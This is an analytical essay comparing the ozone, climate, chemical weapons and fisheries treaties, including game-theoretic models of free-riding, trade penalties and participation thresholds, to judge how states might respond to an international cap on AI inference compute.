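# What Costly Treaties Predict for International Limits on AI Inference

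## The treaties compared, and what a limit on AI inference is

An international limit on AI inference would be a treaty rule capping the computing power that companies and governments use to run trained AI models. No such treaty exists, but states have joined many others under which each accepts a cost at home to reduce a shared risk. Some of these have worked far better than others. Four cases have long records: the protection of the ozone layer, the two main climate agreements, the ban on chemical weapons, and the quotas for shared fish stocks.

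### What each treaty restricts, and whom it binds

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet rays. States adopted it in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says the first controls covered only halons and some CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans). Only developed countries had to act on them at once, and developing countries had a grace period in which they could increase their use of the chemicals. Amendments in 1990, 1992 and 1999 brought in further chemicals. A 1997 amendment added a licensing system for imports and exports, and the same meeting banned trade in methyl bromide, one of the chemicals added in 1992, with states that had not accepted controls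 on it. The protocol now has universal membership, with 198 parties.

The protocol's newest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016 and in force since January 2019, covers HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which replaced many of the older chemicals in cooling equipment. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. Developed countries began cutting them in 2019, most developing countries were due to freeze their use in 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, expects global use to fall by 80 to 85 per cent by 2047. Each amendment needs its own ratifications, so a state can belong to the protocol without being bound by the newest amendment, and about two dozen are in that position. The International Institute of Refrigeration's notice *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify Kigali in August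 2026. By comparison, 197 parties have ratified all the earlier amendments.

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are both treaties on greenhouse gas emissions under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). States adopted Kyoto in December 1997. It set binding targets only for 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012 (UNFCCC, *The Kyoto Protocol*). It did not come into force until February 2005 because it first needed fifty-five ratifications, including enough of the industrialised emitters (United Nations, 2008). Kyoto has 192 parties, but the United States signed it and never ratified it (Environment & Society Portal, *Kyoto Protocol*). States were so slow to ratify a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, that it took legal effect only on 31 December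 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

The Paris Agreement was adopted in December 2015 and came into force within a year. Each party sets its own target rather than negotiating it, in a plan called a nationally determined contribution, and every five years submits a new plan that should go further than the last. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of 27 January 2026, the day the United States left for the second time. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the United States approved the agreement in 2016, withdrew under the first Trump administration, returned in February 2021, and then withdrew again, announcing that it would also leave the parent convention. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *United States Exits Paris Agreement*. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent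 officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that American lawmakers and governors at the November 2026 climate summit promised a return, while the federal government stayed away.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than any of these on paper. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it obliges them to declare and destroy the weapons and weapons plants they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. The awkward part is that many of the ingredients have ordinary uses, and the convention expressly leaves states the right to make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, a right set out in Article VI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* reproduces. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe how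 three lists, or schedules, handle this:

- Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Parties may trade them only with each other, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no party may hold more than a tonne in all for those purposes.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol for dyeing textiles. Since 2000 parties may not trade these with outsiders either.
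- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics. Outsiders may buy them if they certify what they will do with them.

In August 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties. The *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, lists the four states outside it: Israel, which signed in 1993 but has not ratified, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan, which have neither signed nor ratified.

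No single treaty governs fishing quotas. States manage stocks that cross borders or roam the high seas through regional bodies, such as the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, whose founding convention dates from 1966. The members agree on a total allowable catch, the most fish that boats may take from the stock in a year, and divide it into national quotas. Each body binds its own members, which number from a handful of states to several dozen. Two global treaties provide the legal basis for this system. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gained its 172nd party, Cambodia, in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*. The narrower Fish Stocks Agreement builds on that convention and covers highly migratory stocks and straddling stocks, which live partly in national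 waters and partly on the high seas. The United Nations' *The UNFSA Toolkit* summarises its aim as the long-term conservation and sustainable use of these stocks. The agreement opened for signature in 1995, came into force in 2001 and has 94 parties, according to the encyclopaedia entry *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*.

### Ratification, compliance and depth

Ranking the treaties by these membership figures, with ozone at the top and fish at the bottom, would compare them only on ratification, the formal step by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed. (A state that never signed can join later by acceding, with the same effect.) The ranking would leave out compliance and depth. Compliance means doing what the treaty requires, whether or not the treaty caused it. Depth means how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

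A small example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a country would emit 100 units of some gas without a treaty. A treaty limit of 100 has zero depth, because the country can ratify it and comply perfectly without changing anything. With a limit of 70, the country might cut its emissions to 80 because of the treaty. It would then have broken the limit but still reduced its emissions by 20 units. In practice, nobody observes the 100. Analysts have to estimate what a state would have done without the treaty, and much of the dispute about whether treaties work is about that estimate.

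Many states that ratified these treaties had to do little to comply. About four in five of Kyoto's parties had no emission target, so their ratification is very little evidence of what burdens states will accept. Russia and Ukraine did have targets, but these were measured against 1990, just before their heavy industry collapsed, so compliance took almost no effort. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with no arsenal and no declarable chemical plant has to do little more than pass some domestic laws and file some reports. Yet it counts as one ratification, just like the United States, which had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agent.

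Ratification does not guarantee compliance either. North Korea belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and in November 2025 the other parties suspended its right to trade in HCFCs, an intermediate generation of refrigerants. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes this as the first suspension of its kind. Reported compliance can also differ from actual compliance. Atmospheric measurements point to more HFC-23, a particularly potent HFC, than states' reports account for, and in November 2026 the parties were still asking their scientists to explain the gap, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

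Deeper treaties may even win fewer ratifications, since demanding obligations give states a reason to stay out. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that Kyoto's strict collective targets probably put off the United States and others, while Paris drew in nearly every country because a party must submit a goal but has no legal duty to reach it. This is plausible, but Kyoto also set no targets for China or India, whereas Paris asks every party for a plan. American objections to Kyoto may therefore have had as much to do with which countries were exempt as with how strict the targets were. Shallow obligations also don't guarantee membership, since the United States has withdrawn from Paris twice.

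### Four kinds of cost

How much depth a state will accept depends on the cost, and the word covers at least four things:

- *Lost output* is the goods or services that a country goes without.
- *Replacement of equipment* is the expense of getting the same service by other means.
- *Inspection and paperwork* covers declarations, licences, visits from inspectors and the staff to deal with them.
- *Forgone advantage* is the military or commercial edge that a state gives up.

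Forgone advantage differs from the rest because it depends on what rivals do. If two armies give up the same weapon, neither may be any weaker against the other, but if one cheats, the other loses a great deal. By contrast, a factory owner who replaces a cooling system pays the same amount whatever happens abroad.

The main cost of the Montreal Protocol is replacing equipment. People wanted cold food and cool buildings and didn't care whether CFCs provided them, and today ammonia, propane and newer synthetic refrigerants can replace HFCs in many uses. Countries that use very little refrigerant are a partial exception. At the July 2026 talks, the protocol's technical panel confirmed that its funding estimates for these countries consist mainly of fixed and training costs, and Cuba argued that such costs weigh more heavily on small consumers.

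The climate agreements are harder to classify. When states negotiated Kyoto, fossil fuels powered most of the world economy and the alternatives were expensive, so governments mainly feared lost output. Since then, the cost has shifted towards replacing equipment. The UNFCCC says zero-carbon options are becoming competitive in sectors that produce a quarter of emissions, led by power and transport. A climate secretariat has reason to be optimistic, but the direction of the shift is not in much doubt. For countries that depend on selling oil, gas or coal, lost output remains the main cost.

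The main burden of the chemical weapons treaty depends on the state. The few states with arsenals gave up a military option and also had to pay to destroy their stocks, an expense that fits none of the four headings neatly. For nearly everyone else, the main burden is inspection and paperwork. All parties with relevant chemicals or plants must declare their past and expected activities each year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes a forecast for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, a plan and then a report on the destruction of any old munitions found, and a separate report on defensive programmes. These requirements are tedious, but they are unlikely to keep any state out. Forgone military advantage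 more likely explains why Israel, Egypt and North Korea are not parties, though probably not why South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011, is not.

Fishing quotas reduce output immediately because boats stay in port. The stock may then recover and support larger catches later, so a quota is partly an investment. It succeeds only if the other fleets also fish less.

### Training, inference and a limit on inference

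An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and a developer does most of it before releasing the model. Inference is running the trained model to serve users or do work, such as answering a question, writing a program, or carrying out each step of a task. The two overlap somewhat, because in some training methods the model produces millions of trial answers and learns from the graded results. A treaty's drafters would have to decide whether that work counts as training or inference. The same chips can do both.

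Engineers measure computing work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and computing speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a cap of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would limit it to roughly 500,000 tokens a second.

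An inference limit is a treaty rule that caps the computing power used for inference, either per system or in total. A per-system cap restrains how much any one AI system can do, but not how many systems there are. A total cap restrains all systems together, but has to be divided among states. Neither cap fixes the amount of useful work, because computation can become more efficient. If engineers halve the computation each token needs, the same cap permits twice the output, so a limit that looks strict at signing could become shallow within a few years unless the parties keep lowering it.

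Existing treaty proposals mostly aim at training. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap on training computation that the NATO states and China have signed, and points out that AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. Finke also places AI between two kinds of treaty, because its possible harm resembles that of nuclear and biological weapons, while the economic benefits that states would forgo resemble the cost of environmental regulation. The comparison with environmental regulation seems stronger for inference, because a cap on training mostly delays benefits that nobody has yet, while a binding cap on inference would take away services that people and firms already use.

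Which older treaty an inference limit would most resemble depends on how easily AI can be replaced and how the limit is designed. Montreal would be the best guide if smaller models or ordinary software could supply most of the lost service. The climate agreements would be closer if AI use runs through the whole economy and has no cheap replacement. If states instead banned a few dangerous uses and asked for declarations about the rest, the limit would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of phosgene. If they fixed a world total and bargained over shares, it would resemble fishing agreements. Forgone advantage over rivals complicates all four comparisons. The Harvard International Review article doubts that the United States and China would restrain themselves over AI as readily as over emissions, because each sees AI as part of its competition with the other. An inference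 limit could well require states to give up both advantage and output, and none of the four older arrangements made most of its members give up both in full.

| Case | Restricted activity | Main cost | Payer | Substitute | Side payment | Penalty for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Making and using ozone-destroying chemicals and HFCs | Replacement of equipment | Chemical and cooling industries; richer states on behalf of poorer ones | Other refrigerants and processes, available for most uses | A fund for developing countries' incremental costs | Bans on trade in controlled chemicals |
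| Kyoto and Paris | Emitting greenhouse gases | Lost output at first, then increasingly replacement of equipment | Energy users and fuel producers; under Kyoto, in industrialised states only | Low-carbon energy, expensive at first and now competitive in some sectors | Climate finance; under Kyoto, also credits for projects in poorer states | None in the treaties themselves |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | Inspection and paperwork; for states with arsenals, forgone military advantage | Governments and chemical firms | Other weapons; industry keeps its peaceful uses | Mostly training and technical help | No purchases of the more dangerous listed chemicals from parties |
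| Fishing quotas | Catching fish from shared stocks | Lost output | Fishing fleets | Other stocks and farmed fish, both imperfect | Seldom money; sometimes a larger share of the catch | Loss of lawful access to the stock, hard to enforce on the high seas |

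## Why states stay out of costly treaties, and how trade penalties change that

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, and a member can usually end its obligations by giving notice. A lasting treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the implications in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The main obstacle is free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' efforts to reduce a risk without contributing to them.

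### A treaty among a hundred identical states

Suppose, in the simplest version of Barrett's model, that 100 identical states each choose whether to cut their emissions of some gas. Cutting costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. A state that cuts alone ends up 6 worse off. If all 100 cut, each gets a benefit of 400 and ends up 390 better off.

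The states decide in three steps. First, each state chooses whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together whether to cut, doing whatever is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider chooses for itself, and none of them cuts because cutting would leave it 6 worse off.

In a treaty of two, each member would get 8 from the cuts and pay 10, so neither would cut. With three members, each would get 12 and pay 10, so three is the smallest group that gains from cutting. Each of the three has good reason to stay, because if it left, the other two would stop cutting and its net gain would fall from 2 to zero.

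A fourth member, by contrast, does better by leaving. The other three still find cutting worthwhile and carry on, so it gets 12 outside, compared with 16 − 10 = 6 inside. For the same reason, no outsider has a reason to become the fourth member.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (cutting would lose each of them 2, so they don't cut) | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
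| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 390 | 396 |

So the stable treaty has three members. Their cuts bring the world 1,200 in benefits and cost 30, a net gain of 1,170. If every state cut, the net gain would be 39,000, so the treaty achieves 3 per cent of the possible gain. The 97 free-riders gain more from it than the members do.

The number of members in a stable treaty is the cost of a cut divided by the benefit it brings to each state, rounded up. In the example, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so the treaty has three members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, which is the same ratio, and also get three members however many states share the problem. Adding states to the example increases the gain that states miss but doesn't enlarge the treaty.

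In this model, large treaties form when there is little to gain. Suppose each cut benefits every state by only 0.11 instead of 4. The stable treaty then has 91 members, because it takes that many for a cut to be worth 10 to them combined. If all 100 states cut, the total gain would be only 100, so nearly every state joins a treaty that achieves little.

If the cost of a cut falls below 4, say to 3, each state gains 1 by cutting, whatever the others do, so all 100 cut without a treaty. They might still sign one with full membership and perfect compliance, but it would have no depth, because they would have made the same cuts without it.

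### Is the model too pessimistic?

Real treaties often have far more members than the model predicts. One explanation is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a free-rider later. If the 99 other states in the example threatened to stop cutting whenever one left, leaving would be foolish. Barrett replies, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that this overlooks renegotiation. Each of the 99 would give up a gain of 386 to carry out the punishment, so they would soon agree to start cutting again, and the state thinking of leaving knows that. Repetition works well between two states but may not support full cooperation among three or more.

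Barrett also argues that states can free-ride even after joining a treaty. They can negotiate by consensus, all join, and each promise too little. This fits the Paris Agreement rather well, and it means that wide membership is poor evidence against the model.

The statistical evidence supports part of the theory. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys studies of which states ratify which environmental treaties. The largest comparison of treaties it covers, of 200 agreements, found that tighter obligations reduced participation, as the model would predict, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. The enforcement result is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty with penalties, although negotiators may include enforcement mainly where they already expect states to accept it.

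The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a government may want a treaty that its legislature refuses to approve. In *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, Cole, Lake and Zissimos model ratification as a contest between lobbies for and against the treaty. Each side's effort depends on whether it expects other countries to ratify, so one country's hesitation can strengthen the treaty's opponents in another.

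### Adding a penalty for outsiders

Suppose the members penalise any state that stays out, for instance by refusing to trade with it. An outsider enjoys everyone else's cuts either way, so the only question is whether the penalty outweighs the net cost of 6 that it would bear by joining and cutting. It joins once the penalty reaches 6. (At exactly 6 it is indifferent, and the example counts it as joining.)

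A trade penalty is usually larger when more states impose it. An industry that can survive losing access to three markets could be ruined by losing access to ninety. Suppose there are 100 states, and each treaty member imposes a penalty of 0.1 on every outsider. With 30 members, an outsider loses 3, which is less than it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With 60 members, it loses 6, and joining becomes the better choice. Each new member then raises the penalty on the remaining outsiders, until all 100 states have joined.

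This creates a tipping point at 60 members. Below it, members other than the original three do better by leaving, and the treaty shrinks back to three. Above it, every state joins. The costs and benefits of cutting are the same in both outcomes, so the world gains either 1,170 or 39,000 depending on whether enough states expect the others to join.

A minimum-participation rule deals with this problem by delaying the treaty's entry into force until a set number of states have ratified, in this case 60. A state can ratify early without risk, because it owes nothing until 59 others have ratified. Once they have, the penalty is large enough to bring in everyone else. Without the rule, the first states to join would pay for their cuts while the penalty was still too weak to attract others, so each would prefer to wait. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*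 (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty had such a rule. When the threat works, members never restrict trade, because every state has joined.

The rule is much less useful without a penalty. Suppose a treaty needs all 100 states to ratify it. Under the rule, each state would lose 390 by refusing, because its refusal would stop the treaty. But if only one state refused, the other 99 would each gain 386 by going ahead anyway, and the last state could count on them to do so. With a penalty, the rule only has to hold until the sixtieth ratification.

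Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of 55 agreements in which treaties with participation thresholds attracted more ratifications. But negotiators choose the thresholds, so the correlation doesn't show whether the thresholds caused the additional ratifications.

### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to this design. To enter into force, it needed at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Its Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties, the states outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* records that within three years they also had to list products containing the chemicals, so that they could stop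 importing those as well.

Negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, experts judged this ban impracticable and the parties never adopted it. A limit on AI inference would face the same problem because customs officers can inspect a chip but cannot tell how much inference went into a piece of software.

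A threat to stop trading is easy to doubt because refusing to trade normally hurts both sides. Barrett argues that leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to states that are not bound, made the threat believable in the case of CFCs, even though it also makes free-riding worse. If parties stopped making CFCs while a non-party carried on, production could move to the non-party and the chemicals could come back as imports. The parties' cuts would then have achieved little, and their own firms would have lost business. Banning imports protected both the ozone layer and those firms, so the parties had reasons to carry out the threat.

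The protocol's accounting rules also helped. They limit both production and consumption, and define consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a party could not meet its limits by closing a factory at home and buying the same chemicals abroad.

Barrett wrote that, as of 2008, the parties had never had to impose the trade restrictions on outsiders. The threat of restrictions may have persuaded states to join, or those states may have been going to join anyway. To tell which, one needs to know whether some states joined *because* others had.

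Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which states ratified treaties to estimate how strongly governments responded to one another's decisions, and in which direction. Wagner models a treaty as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and membership becomes more attractive over time. Governments join sooner than they would have alone if one state's ratification encourages others to ratify, and later if it encourages free-riding. Wagner applied the model to the Montreal Protocol and, for comparison, to European trade agreements and German investment treaties, then simulated what would have happened under other conditions.

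Barrett and Dannenberg report the finding that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other states to ratify because of the trade restriction. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, also cites Wagner for the view that the trade measures made ratification nearly universal. The tipping-point model predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of free-riding.

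The evidence is good, but it comes from a single treaty and from a model that has to separate imitation from shared causes, such as the news about the ozone hole that reached every government in the same years. The parties also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, which gave many of the later members a separate reason to join. Barrett thinks the payments and the threat of a trade ban worked together, since a ban on a poor country looks much fairer when someone has offered to cover its costs.

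The most important states may have needed no threat. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. In terms of the example, its cost was below 4. Article 4 cannot explain why such a state joined, though it may well explain why states with less to gain followed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* credits the trade bans with stopping industries from moving to non-parties while keeping their old markets, but it also lists features that made ozone an easier problem from the start, including reasonable substitutes and a harm that people could easily understand.

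Most states have already ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, even though its ban on trade with states outside it begins only in 2033. Some may have ratified in anticipation of the ban, but a threat seven years away is weak. This suggests that payments, available substitutes or habit can bring in most states without much help from trade penalties. However, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that states opening up their trade ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster, so access to markets may also work as a reward.

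Negotiators have also used trade penalties in other areas, including bans on selling listed chemicals to states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and bans on importing fish caught by fleets that ignore quotas.

### Kyoto's penalty, and Paris without one

The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty, but a state could only impose it on itself. If a party emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period, it had to make up 130 tonnes in the next. Barrett points out several ways to avoid paying:

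- The next period's limits were still to be negotiated, and each state had to agree to its own. A state facing a deduction could insist on a limit generous enough to cancel it.
- A state could miss its second target too, and carry the debt forward indefinitely.
- Binding consequences required an amendment to the protocol, which would have applied only to states that ratified it. The parties never adopted one.
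- A state could leave.

Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, by Barrett's figures. It withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, before anyone could apply the deduction.

Kyoto let states with spare emission permits sell them to states that needed more, and the one punishment other parties could impose was to bar an offender from this trade. Excluding a large seller would have raised the price for every buyer, and excluding a large buyer would have lowered it for every seller. Either way, some compliant parties would have lost money, so there was reason to doubt that they would agree to the punishment.

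Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), where an injured state can retaliate on its own. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared counter-tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. The United States withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The threat worked because trade takes place between two parties and either can withhold it from the other, whereas a state cannot withhold a stable climate from a single offender.

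Kyoto had a minimum-participation rule, but the treaty did not penalise outsiders, so there was no tipping point at which joining became better than staying out. The rule may even have weakened the treaty's commitments. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty was harder to bring into force without the remaining industrialised emitters. Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify, and they got it.

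Barrett doubts that adding a stronger penalty to the Kyoto Protocol, with everything else unchanged, would have saved it. States that expect real punishment will bargain for easier targets, so they still free-ride, by committing to smaller cuts. The negotiators should have asked which obligations they could enforce before choosing emission targets.

The Paris Agreement has no penalties, and its compliance committee may only help and advise parties. The agreement relies on publicity, since governments can compare each other's plans with the common goal and see who carried theirs out. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in a laboratory game in which some groups reviewed each other's pledges. In slides summarising the experiment, Barrett reports that review led players to set higher targets and make bigger pledges but did not raise their contributions. Real governments have voters and a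 reputation to think about, which laboratory players mostly lack, but the gap between pledges and contributions is what the free-riding model predicts.

### Climate clubs and the problem of retaliation

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would add the penalty on outsiders that Kyoto and Paris lacked. Members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be the same regardless of how much carbon went into each product, since its purpose would be to make staying out expensive. In Nordhaus's simulations, no substantial coalition held together without penalties, but fairly small tariffs could support a large one.

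A blunt tariff is easier to set than the alternative, a border charge on the carbon emitted in making each import. Such a charge offsets leakage but does little about free-riding. Barrett notes that it is also hard to calculate, because two identical goods from the same country can have very different emissions depending on how the factories got their electricity.

The main objection is that outsiders would retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate against the club, but Barrett and Dannenberg do not find this promise credible. Schneider and Hagen's *Boon or Bane?* argues more broadly that most studies favouring tariffs assume limits on what outsiders can do.

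In the earlier example, retaliation would move the tipping point from 60 members to 80. Suppose an outsider still loses 0.1 for each member that penalises it, but every outsider now does the same damage to each member. A state that joins escapes the members' tariffs but faces the outsiders'. With 60 members, a state that stays out loses 6 to tariffs. Joining would cost it a net 6 for its own cut and another 3.9 in tariffs from the other 39 outsiders, so it stays out. If each trade conflict cost only 0.05, there would be no tipping point, because even 99 members could not inflict a loss of 6.

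Barrett and Dannenberg prove that, with retaliation, the tipping point always lies above half of the other countries. A government that has no idea what the others will do is therefore safer staying out. A club can still succeed, but only if its members coordinate.

They then tested how well people coordinate by having students at two German universities play for money in groups of five. Each group could keep trade and the public good separate or link them. If they were linked, players who did not contribute lost trade with those who did. In one version, a single vote linked the two for everybody. The other version had a minimum-participation rule, under which the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute. Each combination of rule and payoffs had 20 groups.

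| Gains from trade | Rule for linking | Groups that tried linking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated well, 4 failed |
| High | Minimum participation | 19 of 20 | Almost all coordinated well |
| Low | One vote | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Low | Minimum participation | About three-quarters | Those groups succeeded |

The threshold made players a little slower to try linking and much less likely to end up in a trade war. It worked partly because players who voted for the link could not back out for the next five rounds. Governments can withdraw from treaties, though usually only after a period of notice. The difference between high and low gains from trade is more informative. A club works best among countries whose trade is worth a lot compared with what they would save by free-riding.

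Other objections to trade penalties arise from differences between countries. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries with different fuel demand and different damage from emissions. Depending on the values assumed, threatening free-riders with an embargo stabilised a global agreement, made no difference or did harm. Barrett adds that some states would gain little from slower warming, so a tariff that forces them to pay for other countries' benefit is hard to defend as a legitimate punishment for free-riding. Deterring a state that would save a lot by free-riding also takes a severe penalty, but severe penalties are the least believable because they cost the states imposing them the most.

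### When the threat comes from outside: the shipping framework

A treaty's opponents can use penalties too. In 2025 the United States used the threat of penalties to stop a measure it opposed at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping.

The organisation had looked like a promising place for a self-enforcing climate rule. Barrett and Dannenberg cite MARPOL, its older treaty on pollution from ships, as the same type of success as Montreal. Coastal states could turn away oil tankers that did not meet the new standard, and as more states did so, those tankers became less useful to their owners. The Net-Zero Framework would have amended MARPOL to limit the greenhouse gases from large ships' fuel, per unit of energy supplied, and to charge ships that exceeded the limits. In April 2025 the organisation's environment committee approved the text by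 63 votes to 16, and formal adoption was due in October.

Before the October meeting, the US government warned states supporting the framework that they could face port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. On 17 October 2025 the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year.

In the hundred-state example, a threat against members adds to what a state loses by joining. When each member imposed a penalty of 0.1 on outsiders and nobody retaliated, the tipping point was 60 members. If a hostile power makes every member lose another 2, the tipping point rises to 80. If it makes them lose another 4, joining is never worthwhile, because a state then loses 10 by joining, while even 99 members can impose a penalty of only 9.9 on an outsider. The model also understates the problem by treating all states as identical. A country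 with a very large market and many busy ports can threaten as much harm by itself as dozens of ordinary states could together.

The voting rules helped the opponents as well. Adopting the framework needed a two-thirds majority, while adjourning needed only a simple one.

American pressure was probably only part of the explanation. Oil exporters had opposed the framework in April, before the October threats, and had their own reasons to vote for delay. Some governments may have wanted more time to settle how the charges would work. In April, 63 states backed the text, and six months later 49 voted against shelving it. The two votes were on different questions, so the drop does not measure the effect of the threats exactly, but swaying a fairly small number of governments would have been enough to change the result.

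## How large the costs looked to the states that had to pay

In the hundred-state example, every state has the same costs and benefits, but real states differ widely in both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that this accounts for most of the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto. In his view, American decisions largely determined how both treaties fared, and Americans decided mainly by weighing each treaty's expected costs and benefits to the United States, which looked very favorable for Montreal and very unfavorable for Kyoto.

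### The figures for Montreal and Kyoto

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced the Montreal estimates in the late 1980s. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published the Kyoto estimates in 2000. The table gives both sets as Sunstein reports them, in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and billions of 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| Treaty | Costs and benefits to | Who complies | Benefits | Costs | Net |
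|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | United States | All parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal | United States | United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto | United States | All states with targets | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto | United States | United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto | World | All states with targets | 96 | 217 to 338 | −119 to −242 |

The EPA estimated that halving CFC use would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the costs, even if no other country followed. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' emissions would otherwise keep growing. The agency expected the world to lose half its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent with the treaty.

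Kyoto's benefits look tiny because its cuts were modest and left out developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. Its cost depended heavily on how freely countries could trade emission permits. The table assumes trade among the industrialised countries, and the lower figure for the world counts permit sales by Russia and eastern Europe as income. Without trade, the American cost would have been $852 billion. With worldwide trade, it would have fallen to $91 billion, and the world's cost to $59 billion.

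That last figure is below the world's expected benefit of $96 billion, so a better-designed Kyoto might have paid for itself globally while still costing the United States several times what the country gained.

Other forecasts of the American cost varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study estimated that Kyoto would cost each household $2,700 a year and eliminate 2.4 million American jobs. Sunstein considers the industry figures wildly inflated but notes that they got a great deal of publicity.

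### How analysts build such figures

A figure like $3,575 billion depends on a long chain of estimates. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) projected future CFC use, the resulting ozone loss, and the additional cases of skin cancer and cataracts. It put a dollar value on those illnesses and on damage to crops, aquatic life and plastics. It estimated costs by examining the industries that used CFCs, from car air conditioning to hospital sterilisation.

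Deaths made up much of the expected harm. The agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Economists convert deaths into dollar amounts using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $30 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death.

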